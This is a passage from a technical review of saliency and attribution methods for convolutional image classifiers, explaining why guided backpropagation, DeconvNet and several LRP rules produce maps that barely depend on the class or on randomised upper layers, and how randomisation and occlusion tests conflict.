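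The theorem therefore doesn't strictly require local connections, but without them it needs an impractical number of units. It doesn't require full convolution either, since the averages would be the same if each position had its own random filters. In the one-layer derivation by Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, edges stand out because all positions share one filter.

### Why the plain gradient gives noise

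The same calculation shows what happens if either ReLU condition is missing:

| Method | Average upper weight | Average filter, inactive ones as zero where the rule removes them | Average contribution of a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$ | 0 |
| DeconvNet | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$ | $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$ |

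The gradient uses only the active filters, but it multiplies half of them by negative weights, so they cancel. DeconvNet keeps only positive weights but also includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch and cancel the active ones. In Theorem 2, Nie and colleagues show that both methods produce approximately Gaussian noise, and their maps of the cat confirmed this. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a correlation of almost zero for the gradient on VGG-16, which fits this result.

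Theorem 2 also limits the one-layer derivation, which was the best argument that architecture alone shapes an attribution map. That network adds up the outputs of its units, so every upper weight is +1. The backward ReLU has no negative signals to remove, and the gradient and guided backpropagation maps are identical. If the upper weights were random with both signs, the gradient would vary from pixel to pixel even in areas of uniform brightness, and the edges would no longer stand out. The edges in the plain gradient's one-layer map therefore depend on a special choice of upper weights. Guided backpropagation makes edges stand out with any random upper weights, because its rule removes the negative ones.

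### How max-pooling helps DeconvNet

DeconvNet maps of real networks are much clearer than we would expect from Theorem 2. Nie and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. In the backward pass, the signal returns only to the position that held the largest value in its pooling window. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if any unit in the window was active, the largest value belongs to an active unit. Pooling therefore keeps most inactive units out of the sum, which is roughly what the forward ReLU would do if DeconvNet had it.

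Max-pooling selects the active units imperfectly in the backward pass. If several units in a window are active, only one of them gets the signal, and if none is active, one may still get it. Adding filters can't remove these errors, which Nie and colleagues suggest cause the texture-like patterns typical of DeconvNet maps.

Adding a max-pooling layer to the random network changed the DeconvNet map from noise to a recognisable cat, while the gradient map remained noise and the guided map remained clear. Architecture clearly matters here, but only for one of the three backward rules.

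### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, the signal passes through many other layers before it reaches the first convolutional layer. Nie and colleagues argue that in a wide random network, this signal still behaves like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0. It can then replace the upper weights $v_{ij}$, and the rest of the argument still holds. The approximation relies on each unit having so many inputs that no single weight much affects whether the unit is active.

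Nie and colleagues found that the gradient of a random VGG-16 looked like noise, but guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph in fine detail. A random ResNet-50 gave similar results, with an additional grid-like texture. They suspect that the skip connections cause the texture, but they did not test this.

### Maps for different classes

If a map mostly reproduces the image, it should hardly change when it is computed for a different class. Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the maps for those two classes. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet.

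The random network's gradient maps are noise, and two samples of noise are far apart, so a large distance doesn't show that a map is informative. These large distances seem to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that even gradient maps barely changed with the neuron. They judged by eye, and the same object stood out each time. A distance compares individual pixels, which can change a lot while the highlighted region stays in place, so both findings may be right.

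Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial example, an image changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as expected if they mostly show the image.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that guided backpropagation does contain information about the class. They used photographs that show objects from several classes and compared the guided maps for each pair of classes. The maps had zeros in almost the same places, as the theory predicts, but their average scores differed by as much as 80 per cent of the larger average. Rescaling the maps for display usually hides this difference.

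The theory predicts the pattern of a map but not its scale, so a difference in the average alone is compatible with it. But Gu and Tresp also rescaled the maps of two classes, subtracted one from the other, and found some class information in the difference. In one example, the difference map highlighted a vulture's head when an attack failed, and its wings when the attack made the network classify the image as a kite. The scores of individual pixels therefore contain some information about the class, although the shared pattern normally obscures it.

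### What trained filters remove

Theorem 1 implies that any two random networks of this kind give nearly the same guided map. The theorem does not extend to trained networks, because their filters favour certain directions, so Sarpong and Commey list the similarity between trained and random networks as an empirical finding.

Many trained filters in the first layer respond to edges. Patches without edges hardly activate them, and the forward ReLU removes these patches from the map. Higher convolutional layers remove other patches, so a trained network recovers only part of the image. In the maps of Nie and colleagues, the trained VGG-16 left out background that the random one reproduced. A simple edge detector marked every change in brightness, including those in the background, so the trained network's filtering went beyond edge detection.

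The maps are still useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps from a trained AlexNet to outline the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Their outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 56 per cent for the hybrid with the guided rule and 57 per cent for the gradient, compared with 46 per cent when they used the same blob for every photograph. Since the maps hardly depend on the class neuron, they show where an object is, but not why the network chose its class.

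To explain why the class still doesn't matter after training, Nie and colleagues argue that all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have nearly the same guided map, $F(x)$. Any positive combination of these maps has the same pattern, so

$$E_k(x) \approx F(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

This is the lower-layer premise applied to one method, with the convolutional layers as the lower layers. Their evidence is weak. They show that the weights of two of these units have very similar histograms, but a histogram shows only how many weights are of each size, not which inputs they apply to. Sixt and colleagues add that the backward ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so guided backpropagation loses information from the upper layers in a different way from most forms of LRP.

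Better evidence comes from networks with partly trained weights. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the fifth block, more and more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. This supports the premise that the upper layers don't matter, but the fifth block does matter, and it responds to much more than low-level features.

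They then did the reverse and randomised a single layer while all the others kept their trained weights:

| Random layer in VGG-16 | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | blurry |
| First layer of the third block | clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth block | clean, without the background |

This directly tests the architecture premise. Random weights in the first layer damaged the maps more visibly than random weights higher up. The evidence is a handful of pictures without similarity scores, but it counts against the premise even for guided backpropagation, the method whose maps come closest to what the conjecture predicts.

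Training probably affects how much of the image a layer preserves more in some networks than in others. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares how well a probe can recover image patches from trained and random convolutional layers, and reports that the difference varies between models. Transferring a single property of the trained weights to random ones, such as their singular values or the sparsity of the activations, shifted recoverability in the same direction in every model. The weights therefore affect how much of a patch gets through a layer, even with the same architecture.

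## Propagation rules that discard the upper layers

Guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the class, largely because the method sets negative signals to zero during the backward pass. Most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) don't do this, but their maps also hardly depend on the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues traced this to how these methods divide a score among the units in the layer below, which amounts to multiplying many matrices without negative entries.

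### The z⁺ rule

The shares of the class logit that LRP passes down from layer to layer are called relevance. Under the z⁺ rule, an input $i$ with activation $x_i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k\, w_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $w_{ij}^+$ is the same weight with negative values set to zero. Only the inputs that raised a unit's activation get a share of its relevance. The plain rule, LRP-z, has the same form but uses all the weights. The two rules divide the relevance of a unit with an output of 1 as follows:

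| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Share under LRP-z | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Share under the z⁺ rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both sets of shares add up to 1, but the plain rule can give negative shares, and the z⁺ rule cannot.

The z⁺ rule has several names and justifications. In LRP notation it is LRP-α1β0. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives it by expanding each unit's relevance around a point where that relevance is zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use the same rule in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), but interpret the shares as probabilities. A random walk starts at the class unit and moves down one layer at a time, stepping to each of the current unit's inputs with probability equal to that input's share. The map shows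 the probability that the walk passes through each position.

The shares for one layer form a matrix $Z_l^+$, with a column for each unit and a row for each of its inputs. The whole map is then a product:

$$E(x) = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r$$

The vector $r$ contains the logit of the explained class and zeros for all other classes. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the matrices have no negative entries. Each matrix depends only on the weights of its own layer and the activations below it. Randomising the upper layers therefore leaves the lower matrices unchanged.

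### Why the product approaches rank 1

The columns of $Z_1^+$ are vectors with no negative entries, so no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart. Multiplying by $Z_2^+$ produces new columns, each a sum of the old ones with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. Each further matrix narrows this cone or leaves it unchanged.

The matrix $A$ with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how fast this can happen if every layer has the same matrix:

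| | First column | Second column | Cosine of the angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| $A^2$ | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| $A^3$ | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Dividing $A$ by 3 turns each column into shares that add up to 1. One such layer splits the relevance of class 1 between the two inputs as 0.67 and 0.33, and that of class 2 as 0.33 and 0.67. After three layers, the splits are 0.52 and 0.48 for class 1 and 0.48 and 0.52 for class 2, so the two classes have almost the same map.

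Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 if the matrices themselves approach a limit, and if this limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. In a matrix of rank 1, every column is a multiple of one vector $c$, so the matrix has the form $C = c\,u^\top$. For any starting vector $r$,

$$C r = c\,(u^\top r)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the choice of class and the weights of the output layer can only scale the whole map or reverse its sign, leaving the pattern $c$ unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this for explanations in general with their formula $E(x) \propto h(g(x;\gamma))$. The z⁺ rule comes close to satisfying it for a reason they did not consider.

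The random walk leads to the same conclusion, because it starts at the class, and after enough random steps its position hardly depends on where it started.

The theorem describes an infinite product, so it does not show how close a real network comes to rank 1. To estimate the speed of convergence, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. For non-negative matrices, the columns of the product converged exponentially fast and were identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

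The simulation ignored spatial layout by treating all filters as one pixel wide. In a real convolutional layer, units in opposite corners of the image share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles. Convergence is therefore faster within each position than across the image. At each position, the relevance settles into a fixed pattern across the feature maps, but its total can still vary. Overlapping filters gradually connect the positions, and a fully connected layer connects all of them at once.

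### Why the plain gradient and DeepLIFT escape

The gradient is also a product with one matrix per layer, but these matrices contain the weights themselves, including the negative ones. With negative entries, the columns of the product can keep pointing in different directions. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has columns at right angles, and so does every power of that matrix.

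However, negative entries do not guarantee this. Squaring the matrix with columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives a matrix with columns (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which point in nearly opposite directions. Its powers approach rank 1 as quickly as those of $A$. Whether a rule with negative entries retains information from the upper layers must therefore be tested experimentally.

LRP-z retains the influence of the upper layers because it is closely tied to the gradient. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proves that the rule gives exactly gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs and max-pooling, provided that the biases count as inputs. The relevance of a top unit is its activation, which is also the denominator of the rule. The two cancel, leaving each weight multiplied by its input, and the same cancellation occurs in every layer below.

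The αβ rule lies between LRP-z and the z⁺ rule. It divides positive and negative contributions separately and combines the results with weights α and −β, where α − β = 1. The common choice of α = 2 and β = 1 adds negative entries, but Sixt and colleagues found the rule still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisy. This suggests that the negative entries that preserve information about the upper layers also make the maps harder to read.

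DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but a negative weight moves relevance from one total to the other. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange matters by removing it, so that positive weights carried only positive relevance and negative weights only negative relevance. Each total then came from its own chain of matrices with entries of a single sign, and the altered method converged as the theory predicts. The networks and images were the same as before, so this is good evidence that the upper layers affect a DeepLIFT map because the signs mix.

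PatternNet and PatternAttribution also converge, but for a different reason. PatternNet replaces each unit's weights with an estimate, made from data, of the direction in which its input signal varies. PatternAttribution multiplies these directions by the weights. PatternNet's estimate pulls all the directions in a layer towards the one along which the layer's inputs vary most, so they are nearly parallel from the start. Sixt and colleagues have no proof that PatternAttribution converges and rely on measurements from a single set of patterns.

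### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues introduced a metric, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), to measure convergence in real networks. They replace the relevance at a chosen upper layer with a random vector, propagate it down by the usual rule, and repeat this with a second random vector. At each layer below, they compute the cosine of the angle between the two results. If the product of matrices has rank 1, both results are multiples of $c$, so the cosine is 1 or −1. The network keeps its trained weights, so the metric isolates the effect of the propagation rule.

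The experiments used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Every modified backpropagation method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a median cosine of at least 0.99, though LRP-α5β4 was a partial exception because it converged less strongly on VGG-16. LRP-α1β0, PatternNet and the altered DeepLIFT converged fastest. Convergence did not require great depth, since the median for LRP-α1β0 was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

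In convolutional layers, the metric compares the two results separately at each position. A value of 1 therefore shows that the pattern across feature maps is fixed at that position, but the upper layers might still move relevance between parts of the image.

In a second test, the researchers compared each image's whole map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, LRP-α1β0 on VGG-16 produced practically identical maps when explaining the same photograph as a Persian cat and as a King Charles spaniel.

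The methods fell into the same two groups under cascading randomisation. SSIM stayed close to 1 for the converging methods even after the cascade reached the convolutional layers. For LRP-α1β0, a random output layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, which is possible under the rank-1 formula, so the researchers also computed SSIM for the inverted map and kept the higher score.

Much of the convergence takes place below the fully connected layers. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) made LRP maps for eight active units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, using a photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. The units responded to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda, but the eight maps were almost the same because the convolutional layers largely determined the pattern.

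Sixt and colleagues suggest why users overlooked the problem for so long. Most images in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that marks every object looks correct. When a map seems unreasonable, users can easily blame the network rather than the explanation method.

### Composite rules

Before Sixt and colleagues published their theorem, LRP's developers already knew that some of its rules gave similar maps for different classes. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the αβ rule, when used in every layer, tends to highlight the same features whichever class it explains. Composite LRP addresses this by using LRP-z, or the nearly identical LRP-ε, in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Some versions also spread relevance evenly over the inputs of the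 lowest layer.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object. They divided this share by the share of the image that the box covers, so evenly spread relevance scores 1. They assumed that the networks base their decisions on the objects, and checked this by covering either the object or the background. Covering the object lowered the class score more.

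| Method | CaffeNet on Pascal VOC | VGG-16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-z in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Best composite | 2.72 | 1.90 |

Pascal VOC photographs often show objects of several classes, so a method that marks all of them scores badly. LRP-z did better there but worst on VGG-16, and the composite scored highest on both. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-z's poor result on VGG-16 to the shattered gradients of a deeper network.

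Sixt and colleagues agree that composite maps of VGG-16 change when the weights are randomised, but they say the change mostly rescales regions of the image. The fully connected layers no longer converge, so they can strengthen the area around a cat and weaken the area around a dog. Convergence begins in the convolutional layers, where the αβ rule applies, so the upper layers cannot change which details stand out within a region. The box test is consistent with this, because moving relevance from one region to another is enough to raise the score.

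On ResNet-50, the composite helps less. This network has a single fully connected layer, and the average pooling beneath it sends the same relevance vector to every position of the last feature maps. These have only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters can connect them all. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps still converged across the whole image.

Researchers used different rules for different networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The fastest-converging rule was therefore preferred for the deeper network, where more matrices are multiplied and convergence can go further. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) still lists LRP-α1β0 in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images, because it has no parameters to set and gives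 only positive scores.

Later work favours composites. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) finds the maps they produce for an age classifier much easier to interpret, and Sarpong and Commey describe composites as empirically more faithful than any single rule. Neither point addresses whether the fine detail depends on the upper layers. Binder and colleagues later defended LRP by criticising the randomisation test itself.

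### Subtracting a second map

The other repairs keep the z⁺ rule and subtract a map for the opposite of the class. In contrastive excitation backpropagation, Zhang and colleagues create a "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of the elephant unit's weights. Just below the output layer, they subtract its relevance from the elephant unit's, then propagate the difference down and keep only the positive part. In contrastive LRP, Gu and colleagues subtract the finished maps instead. They can also use all the other classes together as the opposite.

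With the small matrix $A$, the maps for the two classes after three layers were (14/27, 13/27) and (13/27, 14/27). Their difference is (1/27, −1/27), and its positive part marks only the first input. After ten layers, the difference has the same direction, but its entries have a magnitude of only about 0.00002. Rescaled for display, both differences would look equally clear. Subtraction and rescaling therefore make any remaining difference visible, but the maps still converge with depth, and if they converged completely, their difference would be zero.

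Sixt and colleagues make the same criticism of both methods. They accept that contrastive excitation backpropagation increases sensitivity to the class, but predict that its maps would become insensitive again in a network with additional fully connected layers.

The remaining difference can be informative, though. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the highest point of a map lay on the named object. These are the percentages of hits on difficult Pascal VOC images, in which the object was small and another class was present:

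| Method | CNN-S | VGG-16 | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Gradient | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 52.9 | 55.1 | 60.4 |
| Contrastive version | 61.7 | 66.8 | 72.3 |

VGG-16 has two more fully connected layers below its output layer, yet the contrastive version gained almost 12 percentage points, so convergence in this network is too incomplete to remove the class information. The uncorrected method also beat the image-centre baseline by a wide margin. These maps stop at an intermediate layer rather than the pixels, so there are fewer matrices to multiply.

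Contrastive LRP has weaker support. Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 pixel patch at the highest point of each map and measured how far the class score fell. On VGG-16, the score fell by 0.37 for ordinary LRP, 0.38 and 0.39 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.45 for guided backpropagation, compared with 0.08 for a random patch. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, so a method can find an important patch without distinguishing between classes.

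Gu and colleagues also explained the problem differently, arguing that the active ReLUs and the positions selected by max-pooling determine which pixels can receive relevance, and that these are the same for every class. But two maps can be nonzero at the same pixels and still rank them in opposite orders. The plain gradient uses the same ReLUs and pooling positions, yet its maps differ between classes. Sixt and colleagues also reject this explanation, although they describe it as a claim about missing masks and switches, which is not quite what Gu and colleagues argued.

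### The same network with non-negative weights

A 2026 experiment applies LRP to a network that has no negative weights at all. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks whose weights are all zero or positive. They do this with the identity

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

The rewritten network gives the same outputs as the original. However, even LRP-ε now multiplies only non-negative matrices, because there are no negative contributions left. The researchers call this method SplitLRP and start it from the output of the positive network. They randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after:

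| Method | Signed Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.62 |
| SplitGrad, six versions | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.09 to 0.31 |

Replacing three layers left SplitLRP's ranking of the pixels almost unchanged. Judged by SSIM alone, the SplitLRP maps seem to have changed more than those of gradient times input. This is probably because the random layers changed the overall strength of the SplitLRP maps, which affects SSIM if the maps are not rescaled first but does not affect rank correlation or HOG. If the rank is 1, only the strength of the maps should change, not their pattern.

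Zimmermann and Loho also blame the non-negative weight matrices, and results from another of their methods support this. SplitGrad computes gradients in the same rewritten network, but at every layer it subtracts part of what the non-negative weights have in common. Randomising the last layers changed its maps much more.

### What makes the lower layers dominate

For the z⁺ rule and its relatives, the premise that lower layers dominate the explanation is close to a mathematical fact. This dominance comes from the propagation rule. With the same image and trained weights, changing the class changes the gradient but not the z⁺ map. DeepLIFT behaves like the gradient when positive and negative relevance can mix, and like the z⁺ rule when they can't. The conjecture is therefore wrong to treat the dominance of the lower layers as a general property of local explanations.

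The theorem applies to any deep ReLU network whose matrices meet its conditions, whether trained or random, so the similarity between explanations does not come from a prior that convolution imposes on untrained features. Fully connected layers meet the conditions more easily than convolutional ones. Local filters slow the convergence across the image, so in this respect convolutional structure works against the effect.

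The evidence that these maps show low-level features in particular is weaker. Sixt and colleagues note that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, whereas modified backpropagation maps tend to highlight contours. This suggests that the maps miss something the network uses. But the layers that determine the pattern may include most of the convolutional stack, as in the toyshop example, and the upper convolutional layers respond to whole objects.

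The theorem also does not support the architecture premise. The pattern $c$ comes from the lower matrices, which contain the lower weights, so changing those weights would generally change the pattern. CSC cannot test this because it changes no weights, and SplitLRP's near-perfect correlations come from networks whose convolutional layers kept their trained weights.

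## What a map should keep when the upper layers are randomised

An explanation method fails a randomisation test if its map barely changes when the upper layers are randomised, on the reasoning that it must have ignored those layers. Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue that some of this similarity is correct, because the lower layers are still trained and a faithful map should reflect what they do.

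### Two tests that disagree

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test, occlusion and cascading randomisation. An occlusion test hides the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. The further it falls, the better the map matches what the network relied on. They ran both tests on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average score in each map, one after another, with the same regions of a blurred copy of the image. The regions were either 8 or 15 pixels wide. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the result looks less unnatural than an image with patches of random pixels.

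In the cascade, guided backpropagation and LRP did badly because their maps stayed similar as the layers were randomised. In the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues found this surprising because the tests have a similar design, with the cascade gradually corrupting the network and the occlusion test gradually corrupting the image.

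The occlusion result may depend less on learned weights than it seems to. Blurring a patch full of edges destroys much more detail than blurring a patch of clear sky, so a map that only marked edges would tend to pick patches that are necessary for classification. Guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, so it can't rule out this explanation.

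Occlusion tests have other known faults. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), maps of uniform random noise scored higher than Grad-CAM on deletion, a common version of the test. *XU-RS* (2026) points out that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the replacement is unfamiliar and not because the replaced part was important. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion is imperfect and its results depend on the choice of replacement. They argue that it at least examines the trained network, whereas randomisation produces a network that nobody would use.

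*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns a vision transformer for medical images, reads the same conflict the other way. Two explanation methods did well on input-perturbation tests, but their maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the paper advises caution about the good perturbation scores. The disagreement alone doesn't show which test is at fault, so the case for Binder and colleagues rests on their arguments about what randomisation leaves in place.

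### What the trained layers ignore

In the formula $S(x) = f(g(x))$, the lower layers $g$ are now trained and the upper layers $f$ random. If $g$ doesn't respond to a pixel, then no choice of $f$ can make the output respond to it:

$$g \text{ ignores } x_i \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x)) \text{ ignores } x_i \text{ for every } f \;\Rightarrow\; E_i(x) \text{ is small for every } f$$

A faithful map must give this pixel a low score before and after randomisation. In an extreme case, the four-pixel image (5, 1, 2, 4), the unit for the last two pixels was inactive, so they correctly score zero in every gradient map, and the unsigned rank correlation between any two of these maps is 1.

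Binder and colleagues looked for the same effect in VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised everything above it five times, and made LRP maps for photographs labelled "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the ball, the hole and the flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed faint. They then explained the summed activations of layer 12 without using the upper layers, and the lake and the grass were already faint in that map.

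*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar result for a different explanation method, applied to VGG-16 and a photograph of a sea lion. As randomisation moves down the network, the animal's structure disappears from the map before the edges do, because the layers that detect edges are randomised late.

The argument is valid, but it determines only where the map is close to zero, not how the map ranks the pixels that the trained layers respond to. In a photograph, those layers ignore few pixels completely. Even a single pixel in the middle of a calm lake would produce a visible spot if it changed enough. So the argument can explain why the lake stays dark in every map, but not why the fish and the fisherman's hat should keep the same relative importance.

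### What skip connections carry past a random layer

If the weights in one block of a ResNet become random, the input that the skip connection adds to the block's output stays the same. Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above the block as linear, which splits the output into two terms:

$$\hat{S}(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

$A$ is the part that passes through the random weights $\theta_R$, and $B$ is the part that goes around them. If an explanation method explains a sum by adding up the explanations of its terms, the map also has two parts, and randomising $\theta_R$ can't change the part for $B$.

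They tested this on ResNet-34 by randomising a single convolutional layer at a time, in the third block of each of the network's four stages. For three images, they plotted all 1,000 logits before randomisation against the same logits afterwards and found a clear correlation. A simple calculation shows how strong it could be. If the new $A$ is unrelated to the old one and varies as much across the classes, the correlation is

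$$\frac{\text{Var}(B)}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}$$

When $B$ holds four-fifths of the variance, this is 0.8. A map that changed completely would misrepresent such a network, because the network has hardly changed.

LRP can separate the part of the map that comes through the skip connection from the part that comes through the weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in the last stage, the skip-connection part stayed practically the same. The part from the weights changed a great deal, but it was weaker, so the whole map looked much as before.

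Skip connections are a good reason for maps of ResNets to survive independent randomisation, but a much weaker reason for them to survive a cascade. In the ResNet-34 experiment, the logits could stay correlated because the output layer kept its learned weights, whereas a cascade randomises that layer first. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.001, chance level for 1,000 classes, at the first step of a cascade. Skip connections also can't explain why LRP maps of VGG-16 stay similar, since VGG-16 has none.

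### Strong activations tend to stay influential

Another argument applies to any ReLU network. When a unit just above the trained layers receives new random weights, its weights no longer favour any input, so the size of each input's contribution depends largely on how active that input is. A channel that was very active before the randomisation will probably still contribute a lot, although to a different result.

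Binder and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 2. Take a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, none of them negative, such that every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in $X_S$. The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0. If the total contribution of the large activations is positive, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

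$$P(Z \geq K) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

The proof starts from the total for each set, which is a sum of normally distributed variables and so is normally distributed too. The ratio of two such totals has a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and its scale is the ratio of their standard deviations. The small set's standard deviation is at most γ/K times that of the large set.

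Suppose the two sets have the same number of activations and the large ones are five times as strong. Then γ = 1 and K = 5, and the bound is ½ − arctan(5)/π, or about 6.3 per cent. Here are some other cases:

| | Large activations 2 times as strong | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of equal size | 14.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 4 times as many small activations | 25.0% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| 25 times as many small activations | 37.9% | 25.0% | 14.8% |

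The total contribution of many weak activations can therefore match that of a few strong ones fairly often. This matters less for a heat map, where viewers compare the brightness of regions rather than their totals. For the average contribution per activation, γ is inverted, so a larger weak set is even less likely to match the strong one. With four times as many small activations and K = 5, the bound drops to 3.2 per cent.

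To see whether real networks have such uneven activations, Binder and colleagues measured them in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, averaging over 1,000 images. They compared the top 5 to 15 per cent of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50 per cent. The resulting probabilities were mostly low, partly because at least 30 per cent of activations are zero in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

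The theorem concerns activations, so applying it to maps takes another step. Under some explanation methods, if two inputs feed only one unit and both raise its value, the one that raises it more gets at least as large a score. Binder and colleagues prove this for gradient times input, the αβ rule of LRP, and Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all subsets of the other inputs. For these methods, regions with strong activations in the last trained layer should usually stay prominent in the map.

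The property does not hold for the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, because both pass on the weight of an input without multiplying it by the activation. Binder and colleagues describe their guided backpropagation results as consistent with the theorem, but the theorem can't explain them. The proof by Nie and colleagues, in which the active filters add up to a copy of the image, explains them better.

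The signs of the contributions are also random, which fits the difference between signed and unsigned results for integrated gradients. If signs are ignored, the contribution of a weak activation can also match that of a strong one by being just as large in the opposite direction, so the bound in the example doubles to 12.6 per cent. Binder and colleagues recommend signed scores for this kind of test.

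Their proof covers one random unit, but cascading randomisation soon produces many stacked random layers. They use the LRP maps of VGG-16 to show that the effect persists through a whole network.

### Why noise gets the best score

The other half of the paper is about measurement. In the randomisation test, a low similarity counts as a good result, and Theorem 1 shows that noise is an easy way to get one. In the formula for SSIM, the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ of the two maps appears only in the numerator. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

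$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Since $C_2$ is a small constant, this is close to zero. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so a method that ignored both the network and the image would get an almost perfect score.

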